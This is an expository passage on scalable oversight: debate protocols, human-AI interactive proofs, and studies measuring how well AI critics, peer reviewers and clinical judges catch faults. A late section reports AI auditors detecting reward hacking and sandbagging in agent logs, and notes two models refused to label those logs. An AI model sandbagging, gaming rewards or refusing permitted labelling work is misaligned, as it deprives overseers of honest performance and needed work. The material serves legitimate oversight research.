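Suppose an argument has three levels, and each claim splits into 99 sub-claims. The argument then has 970,299 final claims, and a judge would have to check them all to be thorough. If ρ is at most 4 at every level, one game has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing a false answer, and 293 games together have at least a 99% chance.

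Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee. Every dishonest strategy has a reply that beats it, but the right reply may depend on that strategy in a complicated way, and honesty is guaranteed to win only on average over many questions. In the new protocol, honest play is the best choice on each individual question, whatever the opponent does.

This comes close to what Mayo wanted from a severe test. The chance of catching a false answer comes from the critic's own random choices, so the overseer can calculate how severe the test is without planting faults. But the starting probability still matters. If 20% of the answers are correct before the debate, and a correct one always survives, then at least 96% of the answers that survive 293 games are correct.

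But the rules exclude many good arguments. If an argument has *n* steps and all of them must be right, then ρ = n, so a long, valid mathematical proof could lose at the second step of the protocol. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable for arguments that rest on imprecise human judgements, because nobody should trust a long chain of those if one mistake would break it. A proof checker avoids this problem by checking every step.

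The pension game is also a chain. Both subtotals must be right at each of 10 levels, so ρ = 2 and d = 10, and the protocol exposes a false total with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, the same as the random critic. Li and colleagues prove that no other rules can avoid this if the players can only ask for human judgements and cannot use any knowledge of how people reach them. To be right with probability 1 − ε, a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ judgements. Checking the payments with 95% reliability therefore takes at least 922 look-ups, unless the critic has some other way to tell which half is false.

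### A person questioning one AI

People often have to decide whether to accept an AI's answer without a second AI to argue against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) treats the conversation between a person and an AI as an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier who chooses what to check. The person can ask the AI anything, but only checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim count as evidence. The person rejects the claim if a check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit, δ, whatever the AI says.

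One suitable check applies when an AI claims that C is the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers), A and B. Multiplying A and B in full takes a long time, but the person can pick a random list *r* of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which is much quicker. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong C passes five independent checks with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%.

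Extra checks also make the person more likely to reject a true claim by mistake. If the AI responds adequately and the person calculates correctly in 98% of rounds, a true claim gets through five rounds about 90% of the time but through twenty rounds only 67% of the time. Under the paper's assumed figures for mental effort, five quick checks could keep both kinds of error within their limits, while a full multiplication with the same effort could not.

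In other tasks, a single check is less likely to expose an error. If a conference schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement at random finds the problem only 2% of the time, so the organiser might as well check all 50.

### What the guarantees depend on

Each method requires something different of the critic, the judge and the question.

| Method | Critic | Judge | Question |
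|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with perfect play | Finds the best objection at every turn, with unlimited computing | Decides the final point correctly | Breaks down into points that the judge can decide |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Can work through the whole argument | Needs to make only a few judgements | Has an argument short enough for the debaters to work through |
| Prover-estimator debate | Can find the reply that beats this opponent | Decides the final point correctly | Has a stable argument, and comes from a set of questions over which the guarantee averages |
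| Li and colleagues' protocol | Can calculate sensitivity and choose at random | Decides the final point correctly | Has a stable argument, with few enough levels, that the defender can work out |
| Interactive proof with one AI | Is the person, who has checks with a known chance of exposing an error | Is the same person, who makes mistakes at a known rate | Has a definite answer |

The mathematical accounts of debate treat the human judgements as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes this difference from its own model, in which people make mistakes. Suppose program A, which treats every fourth year as a leap year, is under debate, and the judge firmly but wrongly believes that 1900 was a leap year. Even if the critic finds the best objection and leads the debate to February 1900, the judge will decide in the program's favour.

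Irving and colleagues also worried that judges could err, because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion and may not understand the point on which a debate ends. In one of their examples, a critic claims that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is in Lemma 23.8. The critic cannot switch to another lemma if that objection fails, because it has committed to where the first mistake is. The judge may then have to decide whether one statement follows from three others about "free functors" without knowing what a free functor is. Irving and colleagues thought people could do this in simple cases but might miss a hidden flaw in harder ones. When they had two programs debate almost perfectly before a judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, the honest side still lost on 11% of the images.

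Questions about chance cause a different problem. A debater might describe a simulation in which a fair coin lands heads 100 times in a row. A critic who objects to any single toss will lose, because heads is plausible on each toss, even though the whole sequence is almost impossible. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural debate for such simulations.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) use debate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They argue that developers could make training reward the behaviour they want if they had debate, good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments and guarantees that training explores enough strategies. The protocol by Li and colleagues solves the problem of obfuscated arguments only for questions with stable arguments. Whether training would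 produce such good debaters is a separate problem.

Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, discussed the prospects in August 2026 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for many years. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they began by taking turns to state beliefs the other might reject, and the listener raised a hand higher the more he disagreed. Yudkowsky expected superalignment, the task of aligning AIs far more capable than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. His disagreement can't rest on a method he thinks already works, because he told 80,000 Hours that no method now in use definitely works at scale. He thought the AI companies' mixture of approaches could succeed, but that nobody had a strong argument that it would.

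### Whether this refutes Popper

Popper could have accepted the 2018 theorem, because he had no objection to proofs in mathematics. It proves that the winning answer is correct if both sides play perfectly and the judge decides the final point correctly. To apply this to the date program, an overseer has to know that her critic is perfect. The critic may have found every fault that anyone ever planted, but it could still miss the next one. Calling it perfect means that there is no successful objection it would miss, which is another universal statement about objections and no easier to verify than the one she started with. The theorem therefore doesn't refute Popper, because it assumes something he said we lack, a way to know that a search for errors has found any that exist.

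The protocol by Li and colleagues is a more serious challenge to the strict view. Nobody has to trust the critic's talent, because the critic only does a calculation and makes random choices. If an answer survives 293 games that together would expose a false answer at least 99% of the time, it seems stubborn to say that we have learned nothing about it. Miller could reply that this answer may be one of the false ones that get through. Popper's caution about basic statements also applies to the end of each game, when a person decides whether one small claim is true.

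The games also don't test the rule that connects the sub-claims to the answer. Suppose a defender proposes that the date program is correct if it handles most of 99 chosen years correctly. This argument can be very stable, and program A would pass easily, although it is wrong about 1900. The right rule is that the program must handle every year correctly, so an error in a single year makes it incorrect. For the 9,999 years the program accepts, ρ is 9,999, unless the defender has a proof that covers many years at once, like the one that sorts them into four groups. For a law of nature that covers an unlimited number of cases, ρ has no limit. Random checking therefore helps least with universal claims, which Popper said no number of successes could verify.

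## How many faults AI critics find, and which they miss

The theorems about debate describe a critic that always makes the best objection. Real critics miss faults, and several experiments have measured how many.

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who read these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them, even when the summaries were written to mislead. The researchers also compared how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could explain the difference in a critique. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in their critiques. A model that reports no fault in an output might therefore still give it a low score if asked for one.

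In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, so the critic had examples with known answers. On code that contained ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the AI critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers. The AI critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

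AI criticism has since come into ordinary use. King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that the AI conference AAAI-26 added an AI review to the human reviews of each of its 22,977 papers. The American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have announced that they will add assessments from Refine.ink, a commercial tool, to their journals' submission process.

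### A hundred planted errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested Refine.ink and other systems on ten psychology papers, each with ten planted errors. The errors came from a list of 62 kinds, including statistical mistakes, poor measures and unsupported claims about causes. The first set of errors was too easy for the models, so the final set contains subtler ones, some made by deleting text. An AI matched the systems' comments to the planted errors, and Litvak spot-checked the matches.

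| System | Planted errors caught, out of 100 | Comments made | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 (a commercial tool) | 30 | 125 | subscription |
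| All the general-purpose models together | 91 | | |
| All systems together | 93 | | |

Running the same model three times found no further errors, but combining different systems helped a great deal. Litvak notes that another group planted errors in papers from eight subject areas and got a similar result, with 71.6% for its best configuration.

The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. Nobody knows how many of their other comments were right, because Litvak did not measure false positives and the original papers had faults of their own. Developers can build a critic that comments sparingly. Paper Reviewer, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, makes an average of 4.7 criticisms per paper with a precision of 95.5%, while a rival, OpenAIReview, makes 18.6 with a precision of 57.6%. An author may well prefer the shorter list. But if neither system objects to a paper's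 statistics, Paper Reviewer's lack of objection is probably weaker evidence that the statistics are right.

### Faults found and faulty outputs stopped

A critic can flag a larger share of flawed papers than of errors, because one correct objection is enough to flag a paper. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors in Litvak's ten papers. Each paper had ten errors, so the 71 must have come from at least eight papers. An editor who returned every paper that drew a correct objection would have stopped at least those eight. But if the authors had then corrected only the errors that GPT-5.5 named, 29 errors would have remained.

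Suppose an output has *k* faults and a critic finds each one independently with probability *q*. Then

P(finds at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

P(finds them all) = qᵏ.

With q = 0.7 and three faults per output, the critic stops about 97% of the outputs but finds all three faults in only 34%. It is therefore good at stopping faulty outputs, but its list of what to repair is often incomplete. If each faulty output has exactly one fault, the two percentages are equal. To calculate the probability that a passed output is correct, an overseer needs the share of faulty outputs that the critic stops, which many experiments do not report.

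A critic can also reject a faulty output for the wrong reason. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) studies Claude 5.5 models reviewing code changes that look right but fail stricter tests. It counts a rejection as naming the known fault only if the review describes the behaviour that the failing test checks. A rejection that names something else may still report a real defect. If it does not, the programmer who gets the change back may repair the wrong thing.

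### Why an omission is hard to criticise

All the systems missed the same seven of Litvak's 100 errors, and all seven were omissions. From one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the authors' statements that they had registered their plans in advance and had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without those statements, a careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

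An ordinary mistake gives a critic a sentence to object to, and often another that conflicts with it, but after an omission everything that remains may be true and consistent. Suppose an AI writes a date program that should reject impossible dates such as 30 February, but leaves out that check. A critic could read every line and find each one correct. To notice the omission, the critic has to compare the program with something outside it, such as the specification or the critic's own idea of what a date program should do.

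Omissions are hard to find partly because a critic has to think of the missing item among the endless things a document does not contain. Once someone has thought of it, confirming that it is missing is usually easy, because the document is finite and anyone can search it. But models also did badly on AbsenceBench, a test cited by Litvak in which they had to say which parts of a document had been removed, even though they had both versions and only needed to compare them.

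Whether a critic can detect an omission also depends on what it sees. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, studied AI agents that work with simulated patient records. Ghafouri took runs in which the agents had done everything correctly, copied them, and put one fault in each copy. Six AI models then judged the originals and the copies separately. The main measure was

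Δ = P(judge flags the faulty copy) − P(judge flags the correct original).

A judge gets a Δ of zero if it flags everything or if it sees no difference between the copy and the original. In 38 copies, the agent skipped a required laboratory check before placing an order. The final answer was the same with or without the check, so judges that saw only the task and the answer could not detect the fault. They still flagged 56% of all the correct runs.

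When the judges saw the whole run, they flagged an average of 95% of the copies with a skipped check, but also at least a fifth of the correct originals. They did much better than the AI judges of clinical notes in another study Ghafouri cites, who did little better than chance on omissions. Ghafouri's judges had a definite task and a complete list of actions to compare with it. A rule-based program that looked for each required check did better still, and found all 38. Its developers had already specified which checks to look for, so the program did not have to work out what might be missing.

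### Finding a counterexample

Some tests require the critic to prove its objection. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected 324 incorrect programs from the competition website Codeforces and asked models for an input on which each program fails. A computer could check every proposed counterexample by running the program and a correct one on that input.

The best models found counterexamples for fewer than 9% of the programs, although, judging by their competition ratings, they could solve nearly half of the problems themselves. Giving a model the correct program as well barely helped. The success rate of OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, rose from 8.9% to 9.3%. So even when the models had both programs, they had trouble constructing an input on which the outputs would differ.

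The researchers chose difficult cases. They preferred programs that had passed all the official tests until another competitor broke them, and discarded any that random inputs could break within a minute. So the result does not mean that the models missed 91% of ordinary bugs. The models are also several generations old, and an AI has since helped find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, so the 9% is a poor guide to what current models can do.

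The result still matters for the argument that criticism is easier than production. A computer could check a counterexample in moments, but for these models, finding one was harder than writing a correct program. So when a critic finds no counterexample, that could easily be because they are hard to find.

### Agents that try to refute their own work

BlackSwan, the method in which an agent tries to refute each action before taking it, gives some evidence about how to search for faults. The agent must write down its suspicions before looking for evidence and tie each one to a specific part of the code, such as a variable that holds the guest list. It must then mark every suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle yet, so it cannot drop an awkward one.

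Oh and colleagues tested which parts of this procedure matter. The table shows the percentage of difficult AppWorld tasks that the agent completed with extended reasoning turned off.

| What the agent asks | Writes its concerns down before testing | Forms them while testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for this action to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

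Looking for errors instead of support made almost no difference when the agent could form its concerns during testing, but it helped by 5.6 points when the agent had to commit to them in advance. Popper's advice to seek refutations worked only when combined with a precaution Mayo stresses, which is to decide what to test before seeing the data.

Omissions were the most common error for every agent in the study. BlackSwan left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD, a rival method that looks for evidence that each action is right. BlackSwan seems badly suited to catching omissions, because an agent that omits a bill payment has no proposed payment to question. BlackSwan did better partly because declaring the task finished is also an action, and the agent can question whether it is premature.

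BlackSwan's approval of the closing action was only weak evidence that a task had succeeded. It rejected the closing action in 20.7% of the tasks that failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded, so its approval raised the odds that the task had succeeded by a factor of only 0.971/0.793, or about 1.2. ACCORD rejected the closing action slightly more often in successful tasks than in failed ones, so its approval gave no reason for confidence.

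Attempted refutation helped agents less when they had to find a new theory. In *ULTRADISCOVERY*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put agents in a simulated world and taught them a theory that works at first but later fails. Some agents used self-critique, periodically rewriting a summary of their best explanation, its open puzzles and the beliefs that evidence had contradicted. Others used falsification, keeping several rival explanations and choosing tests that could refute at least one.

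Falsification made the agents experiment more. They made no intervention in the world in 18 of 39 runs without any aid, compared with 5 of 39 with falsification. But out of 18 possible findings, falsification added an average of 0.26 and self-critique 0.23, and neither gain was clearly different from zero. Falsification also needed about twenty times as many extra model calls as self-critique.

In the basic version of the experiment, where the agents had neither aid, eleven models that had not been told the concepts they needed rejected the theory's central assumption in 46.1% of their runs on average. No model in those runs proposed the hidden entity that explained the observations. An agent that finds a cancelled guest can usually repair its action by removing the guest, but the agents could not tell from this theory's failure what should replace it. Popper would have expected this, since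 he thought new theories were guesses that nobody could derive from the refutation of old ones.

### What it means for an AI review to be better

King and Worthington make the strongest recent claim for AI critics, concluding that AI reviews of academic manuscripts were better than human ones by every measure they could construct. They used 124 manuscripts that academics had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to write detailed feedback. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, and GPT-5.5 compared the AI review with the human one in 134 pairs.

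Most of those measures recorded which review a judge preferred. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 compared the reviews overall and in up to seven areas, including methods, weaknesses and sources. It made the overall comparison without seeing the manuscript. When it was later given the manuscript too, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. Three former journal editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 comparisons without reading the manuscripts, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026).

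The AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether one AI simply likes another AI's prose. They also kept it when the researchers compared only reviews of similar length. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) describes both checks. An audit against the manuscripts also favoured the AI, finding 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of the AI's claims (5.5%) and 152 in 956 for the human reviewers (15.9%).

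These results are impressive, but none of them is a detection rate, because nobody planted errors in the manuscripts or listed the faults they already had. An AI review could win every comparison and still miss the mistake that invalidates the paper, if the human reviewer missed it too or the judge did not realise how much it mattered.

The biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that editors who have not studied a paper cannot judge the scientific depth of its reviews. He accepts that AIs are good at spotting errors, but points to surveys in which authors judged the reviews of their own papers. In one, they rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Authors at AAAI-26 preferred the AI reviews in more categories, but said the main faults of these reviews included weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and excessive length.

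*AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that the latest GPT and Claude models drew more than half of the weaknesses they listed from the appendix, compared with only 8.4% for human reviewers in earlier years. The models' criticisms of the appendix rarely addressed the main contribution of the paper under review. An editor who wants to know whether a paper's central argument holds should count the objections to that argument, because a long list of objections can make a review look thorough even when few of them address it.

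### Whether critics miss the same faults

All eleven of Litvak's systems missed the same seven of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, at the rates he measured, all eleven would have missed any given error about 0.015% of the time, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. Some overlap was likely, because two of the eleven were GPT-5.5 with and without extra reasoning, but models from three companies and both commercial tools also missed these seven errors.

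Different designers can make the same mistakes. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe a 1986 experiment in which separate programmers wrote 27 versions of a program and researchers ran a million tests on each. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

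Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure this overlap before they use an AI as a second reader. They compare the share of cases that both readers get wrong with the share expected if the errors were independent:

overlap ratio = P(both wrong) / [P(clinician wrong) × P(AI wrong)].

In their invented example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases, the AI in 7.5% and both in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, so the actual rate is 2.1 times as high. The AI is wrong in about 16% of the cases the clinician gets wrong, roughly twice its overall error rate. A hospital that looked only at the AI's overall accuracy would overestimate how often the AI is right when the clinician is wrong.

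In Ghafouri's clinical experiment, the best single AI judge had a Δ of 0.81, and all six together reached about 0.85. The table gives the percentage of planted faults that the judges flagged when they saw the whole run, next to the rule-based program's results.

| Planted fault | Number | Average judge | Majority of the six | Rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
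| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Ignored laboratory result | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Misreported clinical value | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| Action reported but never submitted | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| All faults | 416 | 84% | 87% | 71% |

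If six judges each caught 84% of faults and their misses were independent, a majority of at least four would catch about 94% of faults. The actual majority caught only 87%, mainly because of misreported values, where an agent states a result that the patient's record contradicts. The average judge caught 49% of these faults but the majority caught only 35%, because voting improves on the average judge only when most judges are likely to be right about a case.

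Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts that had called a run safe, and in nine of them the judge had noted in its explanation that the reported value did not match the record. An overseer who saw only the verdict would have missed that objection. The judges also differed in which faults they missed. Only MedGemma, which is medically trained, overlooked any tenfold overdoses, and it missed four out of nine.

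The rule-based program did worse than the judges overall and never detected a wrong code, but adding this different kind of critic to the majority vote raised detection from 87% to 97%.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Yuxiang Wei and colleagues compared human reviews of 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences with reviews by eight AI models from different families. The eight AI reviews combined still missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Together, the eight models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers did.

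The missing weaknesses may not all be errors that the AIs failed to detect, because human reviewers can be wrong. The main measure also gave the AIs no credit for problems that only they had raised. Another study, *Beyond Imitation* (2026), found that human reviewers emphasise clarity and novelty when they list weaknesses, while the AI systems it examined put more weight on validity. Some of the missing weaknesses may therefore be complaints about the writing. If so, people and AIs still criticise papers differently, and an editor gains something by asking both.

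Wei and colleagues also let the models read one another's reviews. The models' ratings moved closer together but did not become more consistent with human assessments. In a separate test, nine models recommended whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews, so agreement among the models did not guarantee agreement with the conference.

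Something similar happens between AIs and people. In a medical trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a model's list of diagnoses included all of the clinician's in 48% of the sampled cases when the model answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's.

In peer review that separation is already weakening, because many reviewers now ask an AI for help. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* found that the share of human reviewers' criticisms that came from the appendix rose from 8.4% to 27.6% as newer models arrived. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) concludes that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in content as well as wording. The overlap rose even between reviews that software did not identify as AI-written. An editor with three human reviews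 may therefore have fewer than three independent opinions.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Most of these detection rates are for faults that researchers planted. This gives the researchers a reliable list of faults to check the critic's findings against, but it also lets them choose which faults the critic faces. Litvak planted errors of many kinds, while real papers may contain mostly the kinds that AIs are bad at finding. Sinha and colleagues used programs with real bugs, but selected unusually stubborn ones.

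Ghafouri also ran the rule-based program on 1,260 unmodified runs, and 25% of them broke at least one rule. The most common problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders and actions that the agent reported but never submitted. The benchmark's own grader had accepted 587 of the runs, and nine of these broke a rule. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. Ghafouri used only the rule-based program to count these faults, so the counts do not show how often the AI judges would have caught natural faults.

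Litvak suggests a way to estimate how common each kind of error is in real papers. Researchers would run the best critics on a sample of papers, sort the errors they find by kind, and divide by the detection rate for that kind:

estimated number of errors = number found / detection rate.

If critics catch 10% of planted errors of some kind and find five natural errors of that kind in real papers, those papers probably contain about 50. This estimate assumes that critics find natural errors as easily as planted ones of the same kind. Litvak also points out that the method fails for any kind of error that no system can catch, because critics would find none of the planted errors and none of the real ones, and zero divided by zero gives no estimate.

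## Whether objections and verdicts can themselves be trusted

Detection rates measure how often a critic finds real faults, but a critic can also allege a fault that is not there, and a judge can believe it. The miscount for 1900 refutes the claim that program A is correct, but only if the program returned two days and the right answer is one.

### How a test comes to an end

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that a basic statement, the kind of report that can refute a theory, must say that something exists or happens at a particular place and time, so that it can contradict a universal law. Other people must also be able to test it. "At three o'clock on Tuesday the program returned 2 for 28 February and 1 March 1900" meets both conditions, because it reports a specific event and a colleague can test it by running the program again.

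But the colleague's report is another basic statement, and someone could ask for a test of that too. Popper accepted that this could go on for ever and that people therefore have to stop at some statement they decide to accept. What they see may cause them to accept it, but he held that only another statement could justify it, and that an experience can no more do so than "thumping the table" can.

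Popper compared this decision to a jury's verdict. Jurors follow rules of procedure, hear the evidence and agree on a statement about what happened, for example that the accused was in the house that night. The court then applies the law to that statement. The jurors' agreement does not make it true, so the law lets a court quash or revise the verdict. The judge in an AI debate has much the same job. If the judge decides that February 1900 had 28 days, everyone can reject program A, and they can reopen the question if someone later gives a reason to doubt the decision.

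### What a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself. To predict anything from a theory T, they also need assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on about their instruments, the starting conditions and whatever else might affect the result. Suppose that

T and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ together imply O,

and that O does not happen. Logic then tells the physicists only that at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false. If they blame T and the culprit is A₂, they may reject a true theory.

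The objection to program A depends on an assumption of this kind, that the dates follow the Gregorian calendar. In 1900 Russia still used the older Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year. A historian counting the days between two Russian letters from that year would get the right answer from program A, but could get one day too few from a program that follows the Gregorian rule.

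Hilary Putnam and Imre Lakatos used examples from astronomy to argue against Popper that a failed prediction doesn't show whether the theory or some other assumption is wrong. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and questioned their list of planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Le Verrier later tried the same explanation for Mercury, but nobody found the extra planet, and Einstein's theory eventually accounted for the orbit. The failed predictions looked much the same, but blaming an assumption was right only for Uranus. Lakatos also invented a story in which astronomers explain a planet's unexpected motion by an unseen planet, then by a cloud of dust that hides it, then by a magnetic field,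 and never count any failure against Newton's theory.

Popper agreed that a failed prediction refutes the whole set of assumptions and that scientists have to guess which of them is false, but he argued that they can test the guess. He allowed them to rescue a theory by changing an assumption only if the change makes the whole set easier to refute. The proposal that Neptune was disturbing Uranus met this rule because astronomers could calculate where to look for the planet, whereas the bare suggestion that something must be disturbing Uranus would have failed. He also recommended comparing two theories against the same background assumptions. If one fails where the other succeeds, the cause probably lies in a difference between them.

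That second method helps less when the doubtful assumption determines what counts as success. A tester can run programs A and C on the same dates and find that A fails and C passes, but if the dates come from Russian letters, A is right and C is wrong. When people grade an AI's work, the assumption most likely to cause this problem is that the answer key is correct.

### Right answers that graders marked wrong

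Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could do in about a day or less. They compared the agents' numerical answers with the experts' own. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right when it could search the web. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they rechecked these with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

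Astra's answers disagreed with the experts', but Astra had not criticized the experts' solutions. The disagreement meant that somebody had made a mistake, and the researchers first guessed that it was Astra. They looked for a mistake because the answers disagreed, so they would not have noticed one that Astra and an expert shared. Shared mistakes are a real possibility, because some of the experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

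Astra also raised false objections of its own. Without web access it failed three more problems, two of which it had wrongly dismissed as impossible.

When an AI's answer disagrees with the answer key, which one is more likely to be wrong depends on how often each is wrong. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong, and the AI's mistakes are independent of the key's. If the AI answers 60% of the questions correctly, only the AI will be wrong on 38% of them, and only the key on 3%. So when exactly one of them is wrong, it is the key about 7% of the time. If the AI answers 98% correctly, the two figures become 1.9% and 4.9%, and it is the key about 72% of the time. An answer key that is accurate enough to grade a weak AI can therefore be wrong in most of the cases where a strong AI's answer is marked as a mistake.

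*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported an even more lopsided result from an audit of older tests. Physicists examined answers that six physics benchmarks had scored as wrong and decided in each case whether the AI had made a mistake, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the question or its reference solution was faulty. On three benchmarks that draw on textbooks and examinations, they blamed the AI for only four of 152 rejected answers. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the same quantity written as √6P/18.

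GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, before the audit and 87.5% after it. The two scores cover different questions, because the auditors reviewed only 56 of the 70 challenges and dropped two they could not repair. But the model already scored 83% on those 56 before anyone changed a question, so most of the gap came from the grading.

The 152 answers the auditors checked all came from questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. This selection is sensible for finding false objections, but it makes their share higher than it would be among all rejected answers. It also meant that the auditors could not find wrong answers that the graders had accepted.

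### How often AI critics object falsely

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, gave twelve AI reviewers altered and unaltered copies of 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning to measure both error detection and false objections. The unaltered copies could also contain real faults, so the researchers could not count every objection to them as false. One AI picked out the clear allegations of error from each review. Panels of other AIs, given the papers, then judged the allegations about citations and general matters, and software checked those about numbers and mathematics.

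For most of the twelve reviewers, under 10% of these objections were false, and objections to mathematics were the largest source of false ones. That rate is low given that the best two reviewers found between 61% and 81% of the planted errors. But it applies to each objection, and a review usually contains several. If each objection independently has a 10% chance of being false, a review with ten objections has a 65% chance of containing at least one false objection.

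The rate also leaves out comments that are open to interpretation, which may cause an author more trouble than plain mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One expert disputed a comment by Gemini 3.0 about a method's accuracy. The expert thought the method's authors might only have wanted to approach the existing accuracy with less computation, and that the real weakness was that they had not clearly shown this reduction. Whether Gemini's objection was false depends on what the authors were trying to do, so no calculation could settle it.

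An overseer who receives an objection wants to know how likely it is that the output is really faulty. With *p*, *r* and *f* as before (the share of correct outputs, the chance that the critic rejects a faulty one, and the chance that it rejects a correct one), the answer is

P(faulty | rejected) = (1 − p)r / [(1 − p)r + pf].

The critic in the earlier example rejects 70% of faulty programs and 10% of correct ones. If 800 of 1,000 programs are correct, it rejects 140 faulty programs and 80 correct ones, so 64% of its rejections are justified. If the AI improves until 980 of 1,000 are correct, the same critic rejects 14 faulty programs and 98 correct ones, so only 12.5% of its rejections are justified. As with the answer key, the percentage falls because there are far fewer faults to find, not because the critic has become worse.

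This matters most when overseers search for rare misconduct. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), AI auditors read logs of other agents' work that human reviewers had already labelled. The auditors could catch more misconduct only by raising more false alarms. When they wrongly flagged 5% of the logs that showed no misconduct, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding an ability on purpose).

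Suppose a company has 100,000 logs and one in a thousand contains sandbagging. At those rates, the auditor would flag 80 of the 100 logs with sandbagging and about 5,000 without it, so fewer than 2% of the flagged logs would contain sandbagging. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but that the ones they could test are not yet suited to tasks that require catching nearly every case. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs.

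### What judges do with a debate

An overseer who cannot tell which objections are false might let the critic and the defender debate them. Most experiments on such debates compare them with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it.

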